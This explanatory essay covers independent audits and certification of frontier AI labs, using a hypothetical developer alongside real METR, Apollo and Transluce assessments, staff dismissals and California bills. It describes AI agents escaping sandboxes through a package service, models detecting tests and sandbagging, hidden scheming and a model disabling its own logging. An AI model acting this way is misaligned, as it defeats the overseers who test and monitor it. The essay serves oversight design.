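The deepest assessment since then is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed staff surveys, computing data and the internal performance figures of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. The duration and interviews match AAL-2, but METR studied only one question and did not have unrestricted access to internal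 systems or unreleased models.

A much shorter investigation followed the Hugging Face breach. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. That is less time than AAL-1 allows, but they studied the internal record of a real incident, which an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary that deserves some caution, METR had also run a pilot earlier in the year that assessed companies periodically instead of at each model release, with access to internal models.

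The four outside groups that OpenAI announced in November will examine some areas in more depth. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks like contract work, which seems right.

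Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The pilot begins in early December 2026, and a fuller assessment is due to follow in early 2027.

The January forecast for AAL-2 was therefore somewhat optimistic. The main elements of an AAL-2 audit became available in the second half of 2026, but only for one topic at a time, and no assessor has yet combined them into a review of a whole company. AAL-3 requires authority to examine any system or decision over several years. None of the November agreements grants that authority, so an AAL-3 audit could begin in 2027 at the earliest.

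### Reading the documents

Pellworth chooses AAL-2, and a team of five begins by reading the safety case, release checklists, decision records, incident reports and alert logs. At this stage the assessor mostly looks for inconsistencies between documents. Under Pellworth's policy, every alert from the monitoring system goes to a duty officer who can stop a run. The past year's log contains nine alerts, but only six have a decision recorded. The assessor does not yet know whether anyone saw the other three.

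Internal drafts are worth asking for because companies tend to write more candidly when they don't expect the public to read them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, the company wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but the difference mattered because readers were watching for a factor of two.

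An assessor also has to know who wrote a document and what they stood to gain from it. Pellworth's release team prepared its own checklists, and its bonuses depended on shipping by June. The assessor therefore flags the June checklist to be compared with the raw test results.

### Protecting secrets

Pellworth worries that an assessor who can examine everything could also leak it. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk, most of them from other industries. Assessors can work at the developer's offices on devices that the developer supplies and monitors. In corporate mergers, a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm can divide the work so that no one person sees the whole design. Non-disclosure agreements and professional penalties back up these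 measures.

The developer must not see the assessor's tests either, since it could train its model to pass them. A secure test environment therefore has to protect each party's secrets from the other. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using areas of a chip that hardware protects from both parties, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses. A simpler precaution is to put distinctive marker text in the test questions. If a later model can reproduce the marker, somebody has probably trained it on the test.

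Most current arrangements control secrets at publication. METR let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. At OpenAI in August, by contrast, METR reported that the company had made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those the report noted. The 11-week Anthropic assessment therefore gave outsiders less evidence to check than the six-day OpenAI one.

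Transluce accepted a tighter restriction, under which it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public report on these terms could not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. This restriction is less of a problem for a certificate than for a published study, as long as the certifier receives the full report. The public needs to know that someone competent saw the evidence and had the power to refuse the certificate.

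Pellworth settles for office space, monitored laptops and a rule that only two of the five assessors may read anything about its training methods.

### When the developer refuses

Two weeks into the assessment, Pellworth declines to hand over the network settings of the test machines, because they belong to the contractor, or the research model's transcripts from March, because they contain a customer's data.

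Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference from a refusal that lacks adequate justification, and they cite financial auditing standards as precedent. Those standards are somewhat milder. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but does not have to assume that the accounts are false.

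The milder rule is usually strong enough for certification. The applicant has to show that it meets each requirement, so an assessor who could not examine the evidence records the requirement as "not shown", and the certifier cannot certify that it is met. If a refusal only left a gap in the report, developers would have an incentive to withhold their worst records.

Some refusals do deserve suspicion, and the assessor can find out which by offering a way to see the evidence that better protects confidentiality. The contractor agrees to let one assessor view the network settings on a screen at its office, which suggests that its concern was confidentiality. For the transcripts, the assessor offers to read copies on site, with the customer's names removed and Pellworth's lawyer in the room. Pellworth still refuses. Confidentiality now explains the refusal less well, and the assessor may reasonably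 suspect that the transcripts contain something embarrassing. The report should state the request, the offer and the answer, and let the certifier decide how much suspicion is warranted.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This disclosure is a good minimum for any assessor that cannot compel access.

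### Tests, and models that recognise them

The assessor repeats six of Pellworth's 30 internal evaluations. Five results match. The sixth is worse than the result in the June checklist because, according to the logs, the release team ran the test four times and reported the best score. Next, the assessor tries to get out of the contractor's isolated machines. They can't reach the internet directly, but they can fetch software packages from an internal service that can. OpenAI's agents escaped by a similar route in July 2026.

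Both findings concern things that Pellworth's staff did or overlooked. It is harder to test what the model itself is disposed to do, because a capable model may recognise the test. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. A model might also deliberately underperform to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging.

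A test result is strong evidence only if a safe model and an unsafe model would produce different results. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that Pellworth's research model would evade its monitoring if it could. A safe model always passes the assessor's set of tests. An unsafe model that does not recognise them passes only 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to

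0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

Now suppose an unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising the tests and always behaves well when it does. It then passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation gives about a 17% chance that a model that passes is unsafe, so the assessor has learned almost nothing from the pass.

More testing doesn't necessarily help. If every set of tests shares a giveaway, such as an oddly tidy file system, the model recognises either all of them or none. Ten passes in a row then lower the 17% only to 16.7%. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the true recognition rate for most models, which is a reason not to put much weight on a clean result.

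A failed test loses less of its value as evidence than a passed one, because a model trying to look good would have avoided failing. Even so, a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do in a real setting. A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. In Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, the models discounted signs that the systems were real.

Assessors can respond by relying less on staged tests. Apollo Research will also examine whether models attempted subversion during OpenAI's ordinary internal use, and whether training rewarded it. The Decoder reports that METR similarly wants incident investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour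 changes. Records of real work have the advantage of predating the assessment. A model may also suspect a test during real work, but any caution this causes is useful there.

Pellworth's refusal over the March transcripts therefore matters a great deal. The transcripts are the best available evidence about the research model, and no number of new tests would replace them.

### Interviews with staff

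In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) assign responsibilities to each group involved with a system at each stage of its life, and supply questions an assessor can ask to find out whether each group carried them out. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and found problems specific to each. This evidence is early, since it comes from two modest systems and six interviews with experts, and neither tool resembles a frontier model.

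Whom an assessor interviews matters as much as the questions. Suppose 12 of Pellworth's 300 employees know why three alerts have no decision next to them, and all 12 belong to the 40-person team that runs evaluations. An assessor who interviews 15 people at random from the whole company has a 53% chance of missing all 12. Interviewing eight people at random from the evaluation team reduces that chance to 4%, but nobody can calculate the chance if Pellworth's management picks the eight.

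OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over this choice in its November pilots. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

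Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct them. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The rule about unsolicited approaches is harder to defend, because an employee with a serious worry about the company would probably have to let the company know they were raising it.

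### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's employees had a particular reason to be careful about talking to assessors. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

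OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

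Korbak says that OpenAI told him, but only orally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

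The other two cases differ. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three also deny leaking to the press.

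The public record doesn't show who is right. The researchers have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI has published too little for anyone to check its account. Both could be partly right, for instance if Korbak shared something that a policy covered, but in a way that everyone had treated as normal a month earlier.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four groups in November. They also feared that outside auditors would get much more limited access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and the November terms fall well short of that. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused the difference.

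Whichever account is true, employees who saw a METR contact lose his job, and who don't know exactly what he did wrong, will tell the next assessor less. Not knowing what is allowed deters them, even if OpenAI acted entirely properly. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which a company that wants to protect its secrets should also want.

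The assessor should agree terms for access to staff before the first interview. Pellworth's contract lists the subjects on which anyone may speak freely and the few, such as unreleased training methods, that only named people may discuss with the two cleared assessors. The assessor picks interviewees from the full staff directory, and managers do not attend the interviews. Employees can also approach the assessor privately. Pellworth promises not to penalise truthful answers on the listed subjects. It can still dismiss someone who sells its secrets, but if it dismisses or moves anyone who has spoken to the assessor, it must give the certifier its reasons in writing within five days. A contract like this can't stop a determined employer from inventing another reason, and legal protection for whistleblowers would be stronger.

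At Pellworth, the fourth engineer the assessor interviews explains why the decisions are missing. The alerts went to the phone of a duty officer who had left the company in February.

### Findings and correction

The assessor now has four findings. Certifiers of management systems commonly class a failure to meet a requirement (a non-conformity) as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the system works at all, and a minor one is an isolated lapse. The route from the test machines to the internet and the three unanswered alerts are both major. Reporting the best of four scores could be classed as either, but the assessor calls it minor because it happened once and did not change the release decision. The requirement to review the research model's behaviour stays "not shown".

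Pellworth gets ten working days to correct errors of fact in the draft. It proves that a manager dealt with one of the alerts but recorded the decision in the wrong system, so the assessor changes the count from three to two. Pellworth also asks the assessor to call the internet route "theoretical", but the assessor declines because they have used it.

Redwood Research, one of whose staff took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, reports that OpenAI gave feedback afterwards that went beyond its redactions, and that the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as making corrections. Some of those edits may well have improved the report. But a developer can soften a finding through emphasis without changing any facts, so an assessor would do better to log every change the developer requested and give the log to the certifier.

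Pellworth then has to fix the causes as well as the faults. It closes the escape route in an afternoon, but the next set of machines could have the same fault because nobody at Pellworth was responsible for the contractor's settings. Pellworth makes someone responsible for them and adds an escape test to every new installation. The assessor repeats the original escape attempt, which now fails. To test the alerts, the assessor triggers one unannounced at two in the morning, and a duty officer stops the run within six minutes.

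### Decision and appeal

People at the certifier who took no part in the examination read the full report and decide whether to grant the certificate, refuse it, or wait for further corrections. They should not narrow the scope to exclude a problem, as leaving out Pellworth's research model would do. They conclude that Pellworth has corrected both major non-conformities, but refuse the certificate because of the March transcripts.

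Pellworth appeals, arguing that its promise to the customer made disclosure impossible and that the best-of-four finding was unfair because the standard does not forbid repeated tests. An appeal needs judges whom neither the developer nor the original decision-makers control. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then the company's executives, then the Safety and Security Committee. That may be adequate for a pilot, but every step is within OpenAI or the foundation above it. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick, independent mediation so that a dispute can't hold up the audit.

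Pellworth's panel consists of two outside specialists and a lawyer. It agrees that the standard doesn't cover repeated tests, withdraws that finding, and refers the gap to the body that wrote the standard. It sides with the certifier on the transcripts, because the assessor had offered to read them without the customer's names. Pellworth accepts that offer rather than go without the certificate. The assessor then finds two occasions in March when the research model tried to switch off its own logging, only one of which Pellworth's staff had noticed.

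## Keeping a certificate accurate as the programme changes

Pellworth repairs its logging, and in January the certifier grants it a three-year certificate. By the end of February the company has started a larger training run and hired a different contractor to build its test machines. The certifier's next visit is due the following January.

A gap between full assessments is normal in certification. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets out a three-year cycle. The certifier carries out a full assessment, surveillance audits in the first and second years, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. The standard requires a certified company to report changes that could affect its compliance, but gives only general examples of such changes. It also allows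 the certifier to visit at short notice.

### How fast a certificate goes out of date

A factory that changes its production line once a year can live with annual visits. An AI developer changes faster, and a simple formula gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that material changes (those large enough to put an earlier finding in doubt) arrive at random, at an average rate of L a year, and that the certifier reviews the programme every T years. At time t after a review, the certificate still describes the programme only if no material change has arrived, which has probability e^(−Lt). The average of this probability over the whole interval is

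(1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT).

If a programme changes twelve times a year, the first change comes on average a month after each review. Under annual review, the certificate is therefore accurate about 8% of the time. Monthly review raises this to 63%.

| Time between reviews | 1 change a year | 4 changes a year | 12 changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 32% | 8% | 3% |
| One year | 63% | 25% | 8% |
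| Three months | 88% | 63% | 32% |
| One month | 96% | 85% | 63% |
| One week | 99% | 96% | 89% |

These figures are only an illustration, and some of the assumptions behind them are too pessimistic. The formula counts the whole certificate as wrong after a single material change, although a new contractor for the test machines, for example, does not affect the company's rules for whistleblowers. It also treats changes as independent, but real changes tend to cluster because an incident leads to new rules and new staff. For the same average rate, clustering leaves longer quiet periods in which the certificate stays accurate. However, the formula is far too optimistic in assuming that every review is instantaneous and finds everything, since a surveillance audit samples only part of the system.

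Twelve changes a year seems roughly realistic. Between July and mid-November 2026, OpenAI had the Hugging Face breach, designated its first Critical model for cybersecurity, had another agent reach the internet during training, and adopted new rules for moving models out of isolation. Four changes in about four and a half months is roughly ten a year, counting only what became public. This was an unusually bad period, so a developer with fewer such events might belong in the middle column.

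The certifier can't repeat a months-long, million-dollar assessment every month, so most of the checking in between has to be narrower and cheaper.

### Three speeds of checking

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a programme about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture, incident response and general security change slowly, so they suggest assessing these in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review. The fastest-changing parts, such as software configurations and the behaviour of a model that customers are using, need automated monitoring that logs changes and raises an alert when a system goes outside the limits the certifier approved.

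At Pellworth, the assessor would return each year to interview staff and test whether a warning reaches someone who can stop a run. The new training run's risk assessment and isolation would be reviewed before it began. A small program on every test machine would try to reach an outside address each hour and alert both Pellworth and the certifier if it succeeded.

With an hourly probe like this, Anthropic could have learned within an hour, instead of after about six months, that some of its evaluation machines were online. The same probe would have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the agents got out through the package service, because it tests only the direct route. Automated monitoring checks only for failures that somebody has already thought of, so the slower reviews have to include attempts to find new ones.

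The monitoring also needs checking. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A certifier that accepts an automated feed as proof that nothing has changed cannot distinguish a faulty feed from a month without changes.

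Models can also change much within a single training run. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning, in which the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Test results from the start of that run would have been much less useful by the end. Signs of scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can also increase during training and then become hidden because the model has stopped writing its reasoning openly. An assessor who tests only the finished model would miss this, so the review of a long run should include some of the intermediate versions that the developer saves.

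### A certificate that lapses

An ordinary certificate is valid until a printed date unless somebody intervenes. Brundage and colleagues want a "live" certificate that states the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and the configuration of its safeguards. The developer would keep current records of those conditions. If a material change meant that one no longer held, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until the certifier had reviewed the change.

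Pellworth's certificate might state that the research model runs only on listed machines, that those machines cannot connect to the internet, that monitoring covers at least 95% of what the company's AI agents do, and that a duty officer answers every alert within 15 minutes. Each of these statements can become false at an identifiable moment. A customer would check the certificate's status on a public register, because a PDF issued in January wouldn't show a failure in April.

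Other industries already have rules for keeping certification accurate. Brundage and colleagues cite information security, where certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They expect this to be harder for AI, because developers update their systems more often and the resulting changes in behaviour can be subtle. There is also no agreed definition of a material change in AI, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds for which errors matter.

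The definition of a change that requires review can be too broad. If twelve changes a year arrive at random and the certifier takes two weeks to review each, at least one review is open about 37% of the time. A certificate marked "under review" for more than four months of the year isn't much use to a customer. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. The certifier could review less serious changes together every quarter and flag the certificate only for urgent ones.

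A worse problem is that the certifier depends on the developer to report most changes. Suppose Pellworth reports 90% of its twelve changes a year, and the certifier reviews each report immediately. The other 1.2 changes a year go unnoticed until the annual audit, so by the formula above the certificate is accurate about 58% of the time. If Pellworth reports only half of its changes, this falls to 17%. Getting developers to report more changes therefore improves accuracy more than reviewing each change a few days sooner.

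Developers will report less if every report burdens them. They might also delay urgent changes, such as a patch that closes a route to the internet. A sensible rule would let developers make any change that only tightens a safeguard and report it afterwards.

### Which changes count as material

The table gives one possible list. The size limits and deadlines are proposals, and a certifier would have to revise them with experience.

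| Change | When the developer reports it | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above the size limit, or a restart with a new training method | Before it starts | The risk review and the isolation of the machines |
| A model gains access to the internet, source code, staff messages or more computing power | Before it gains access | What the model can reach, and whether the monitoring covers it |
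| A test result crosses a danger threshold, or rises sharply since the last assessment | Within three days | The raw results, and the safeguards that the threshold requires |
| The developer loosens a safeguard, or hands a safety check from people to a model | Before the change | The reason, and the earlier findings that relied on the safeguard or check |
| A new site, contractor or design for the test machines | Before first use | Attempts to get out |
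| A new person or rule determines who can stop a run, or the safety framework changes | Within five days | The response to an unannounced alert |
| A model or a person gets past a safeguard | Within 24 hours | The logs, the cause, and any similar cases |

The rule on handing checks to a model matters more as developers automate their own work. If Pellworth starts using a model to choose which alerts staff review, its written policy may stay the same, but every finding about how staff respond to alerts will then depend on that model.

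If this list had been in force when Pellworth's duty officer left, a test alert would have followed within days, and nobody would have had to rely on luck in an interview.

To catch slow decline, a developer should compare its figures with those at the last assessment rather than those of the previous month. Suppose Pellworth's monitoring covers 97% of its agents' activity at the time of the assessment, and coverage then falls by one percentage point a month. No single month's drop looks material, but after a year coverage is down to 85%.

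A developer could still make an important change that nobody listed, so the contract also needs a general duty to report anything that could reasonably have altered a finding. The developer then decides what to report, even though it has the most to lose from reporting. The certifier can reduce this problem by treating a late report made in good faith more leniently than a change it had to discover.

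### From warning to withdrawal

In April, the hourly probe gets through to the internet from one of Pellworth's new test machines. What should the certifier do?

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier suspends a certificate when the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or when the company does not allow the audits or asks for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which would normally last no more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

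Both parts of that last rule fit AI badly. A programme that makes twelve material changes a year would make another six in six months, so a limit of 60 days seems more reasonable. Narrowing the scope would let Pellworth keep its certificate by leaving out the research model.

The certifier should give a warning first when a failure puts nobody in immediate danger. If Pellworth had only been late in reporting its new contractor, the certifier would mark the certificate "under review" and allow ten working days for the paperwork and an escape test. It would suspend the certificate if Pellworth missed the deadline or refused access. The certifier should skip the warning when the failed condition protects outsiders and the danger is present. The open route in April is such a case, because the research model was running on the machine at the time. The certifier suspends the certificate that afternoon,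 even though Pellworth reported the alert itself.

Pellworth disconnects the machine within the hour, but this alone should not end the suspension. The assessor has to repeat the escape attempt, find out why the test before first use missed the route, and read the transcripts from the days when the route was open. If the model used the route, the certifier has to deal with an incident as well as a fault. If it did not, and Pellworth has corrected the cause, reinstatement might take two or three weeks.

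The certifier should withdraw the certificate if a company lets the 60 days run out, fails again from a cause it said it had fixed, or deceives the assessor. To be certified again, the company should have to go through a full new assessment, since the certifier can no longer rely on the old findings. A certifier that could only withdraw certificates would probably hesitate to do so, especially with a large client, so having smaller sanctions makes it more likely to act.

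The register should show a suspension on the day it begins. It can leave out the technical reason until the developer has fixed the vulnerability, because publicly describing an unfixed one would help an attacker. A suspension doesn't oblige Pellworth to stop any work. Its customer may have a contract that depends on the certificate, but only a public authority with the legal power could order the company to halt a training run.

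### Evaluators who stay

Most of these arrangements depend on the certifier hearing about changes in time, which is more likely if evaluators work on site. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work at the developer's offices and have about as much access to its systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. They accept periodic visits as a temporary substitute. American regulators already inspect nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants on site.

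Embedded evaluators can learn of a change from a meeting or a messaging channel before the developer files any notice. They can also compare what the company reports with what they see. When something goes wrong, the access and legal terms for an investigation may already be in place. METR and Redwood Research did not have these arrangements in place when they began investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

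Few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues expect the relative burden to be heavier for evaluators than for developers, because evaluators may have to move staff from research and pre-release model testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed his company to an ongoing arrangement. A permanent evaluator would be hard to justify for a company of Pellworth's size, and automated checks with visits after material changes would probably suit it better.

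### Two California bills

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would put parts of this into law for frontier developers. Neither has passed. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53, the California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face breach, met the current threshold for reporting. The bill would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would also have to assess their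 frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.

The state would also assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. These evaluators wouldn't have to please the developer to get the post, unlike the groups in OpenAI's November pilots. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of both bills, describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and actual enforcement, and notes that the bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

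AB 1 would give the California Office of Emergency Services a power that certifiers lack. The office could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require developers to publish a monthly report on how they divide their computing resources between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify it. The Office of Emergency Services could also cap the computing used for frontier research, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but considers SB 27 much more aggressive, and writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier.

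The monthly reports would be useful to an assessor even without the caps. If research takes 40% of a developer's computing in one month and 55% in the next, the assessor can ask which run accounts for the difference and whether anyone reported it. SB 53 already requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but by default only every three months.

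But the reports would miss changes that use almost no computing power, such as loosening a filter or connecting a test machine to the internet by mistake. The categories also need definitions. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as risk mitigation or as product development, and a developer required to devote a minimum share of its computing to risk mitigation would have a reason to choose the first. The verifier may also lack good records, since METR compared several companies and found that some track their internal use of computing more thoroughly than others (cited by Charnock and colleagues).

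Congress could still override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

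### Growing close to the company

An evaluator who spends two years at a developer learns how it works, but even an honest one may come to see things as its staff do. They rely on the engineers' goodwill for explanations, eat lunch with them, and perhaps hope to work there one day. They may stop asking about a certain kind of alert after the first ten prove harmless.

However, a reviewer's closeness to employees is also part of the benefit. Charnock and colleagues observe that employees may informally tell an on-site reviewer things they would not put through documented channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. A reviewer who kept a formal distance would hear less of this.

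Cooling-off periods and rotation can reduce some of the risk. Under American law, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work with an institution they supervised. Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods mainly to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a developer's competitors, but a ban on joining the developer itself would also make evaluators less likely to be swayed by the prospect of a job there. Rotation helps with friendship and habit, which such a ban doesn't address, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long moved its resident inspectors between plants for this reason. In AI, however, the pool of evaluators is so small that a replacement may well have worked with the same people before.

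A better protection is to have the embedded evaluator only report facts, and to have people at the certifier who have never worked at the company decide whether to suspend the certificate. Once or twice a year, a fresh team could re-examine a random sample of the alerts the evaluator dismissed. If the team regularly disagrees with the dismissals, the evaluator has been there too long. With those precautions, the gain in knowledge seems worth the risk for the largest developers. The serious failures of 2026 went undetected or unexplained for weeks or months, and no outsider was in a position to notice them.

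### Inspection weeks in American hospitals

Researchers have studied whether people in hospitals behave differently while inspectors are present. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, inspects them without warning once every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks and 1,462,339 in the others. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

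Among patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused this gap, they prevented about 290 deaths among the patients admitted in those weeks (95% confidence interval about 25 to 540). The adjusted gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74).

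Because the hospitals did not know the inspection dates in advance, the comparison is fairly close to a randomised experiment. The researchers also reshuffled the dates 1,000 times, and the real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5% of those from the shuffled dates. Still, the lower end of the interval is very near zero, and nobody knows what the staff did differently. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suspect general vigilance, because they found no difference in hospital-acquired infections or most of the other things inspectors look at. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

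The study compares weeks within accredited hospitals, so it can't show whether accreditation makes a hospital safer. Other research on that question is mixed but leans positive. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found positive effects on clinical outcomes, five that didn't, and none that found an overall negative effect. The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals under two accreditors on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in only one, about as many as chance alone would produce.

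The hospital result suggests that people do better work while someone is watching, including on things that nobody measures. An inspector who sees an AI programme only while visiting therefore gets too good an impression of its usual work. A permanent evaluator might prolong the improvement, or the staff might get used to them within a month. The hospital data can't show which, because the inspectors never stayed.

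More frequent surprise visits would help only somewhat. Four visits a year on randomly chosen days have a 29% chance of at least one falling within a 30-day lapse. An assessor who arrives unannounced should therefore spend much of the visit on logs and transcripts from the weeks before, when staff did not know a visit was coming.

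## Who certifies, who pays and who checks the certifiers

Pellworth pays the certifier that suspended its certificate in April, and it could hire a more lenient one when the contract ends. In real markets this often influences certifiers, though the example has so far assumed that it doesn't. Somebody therefore has to decide who may certify, who pays them, and who checks their work.

### Agency, company or professional body

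A government agency could certify AI developers, a private company could do it with a public body vouching for its competence, or an association of assessors or developers could run the scheme. The table compares these three options in general terms.

| | Government agency | Accredited private certifier | Professional or industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Struggles to match industry salaries | Can pay more, and can hire specialists for a single job | Its members know the work best |
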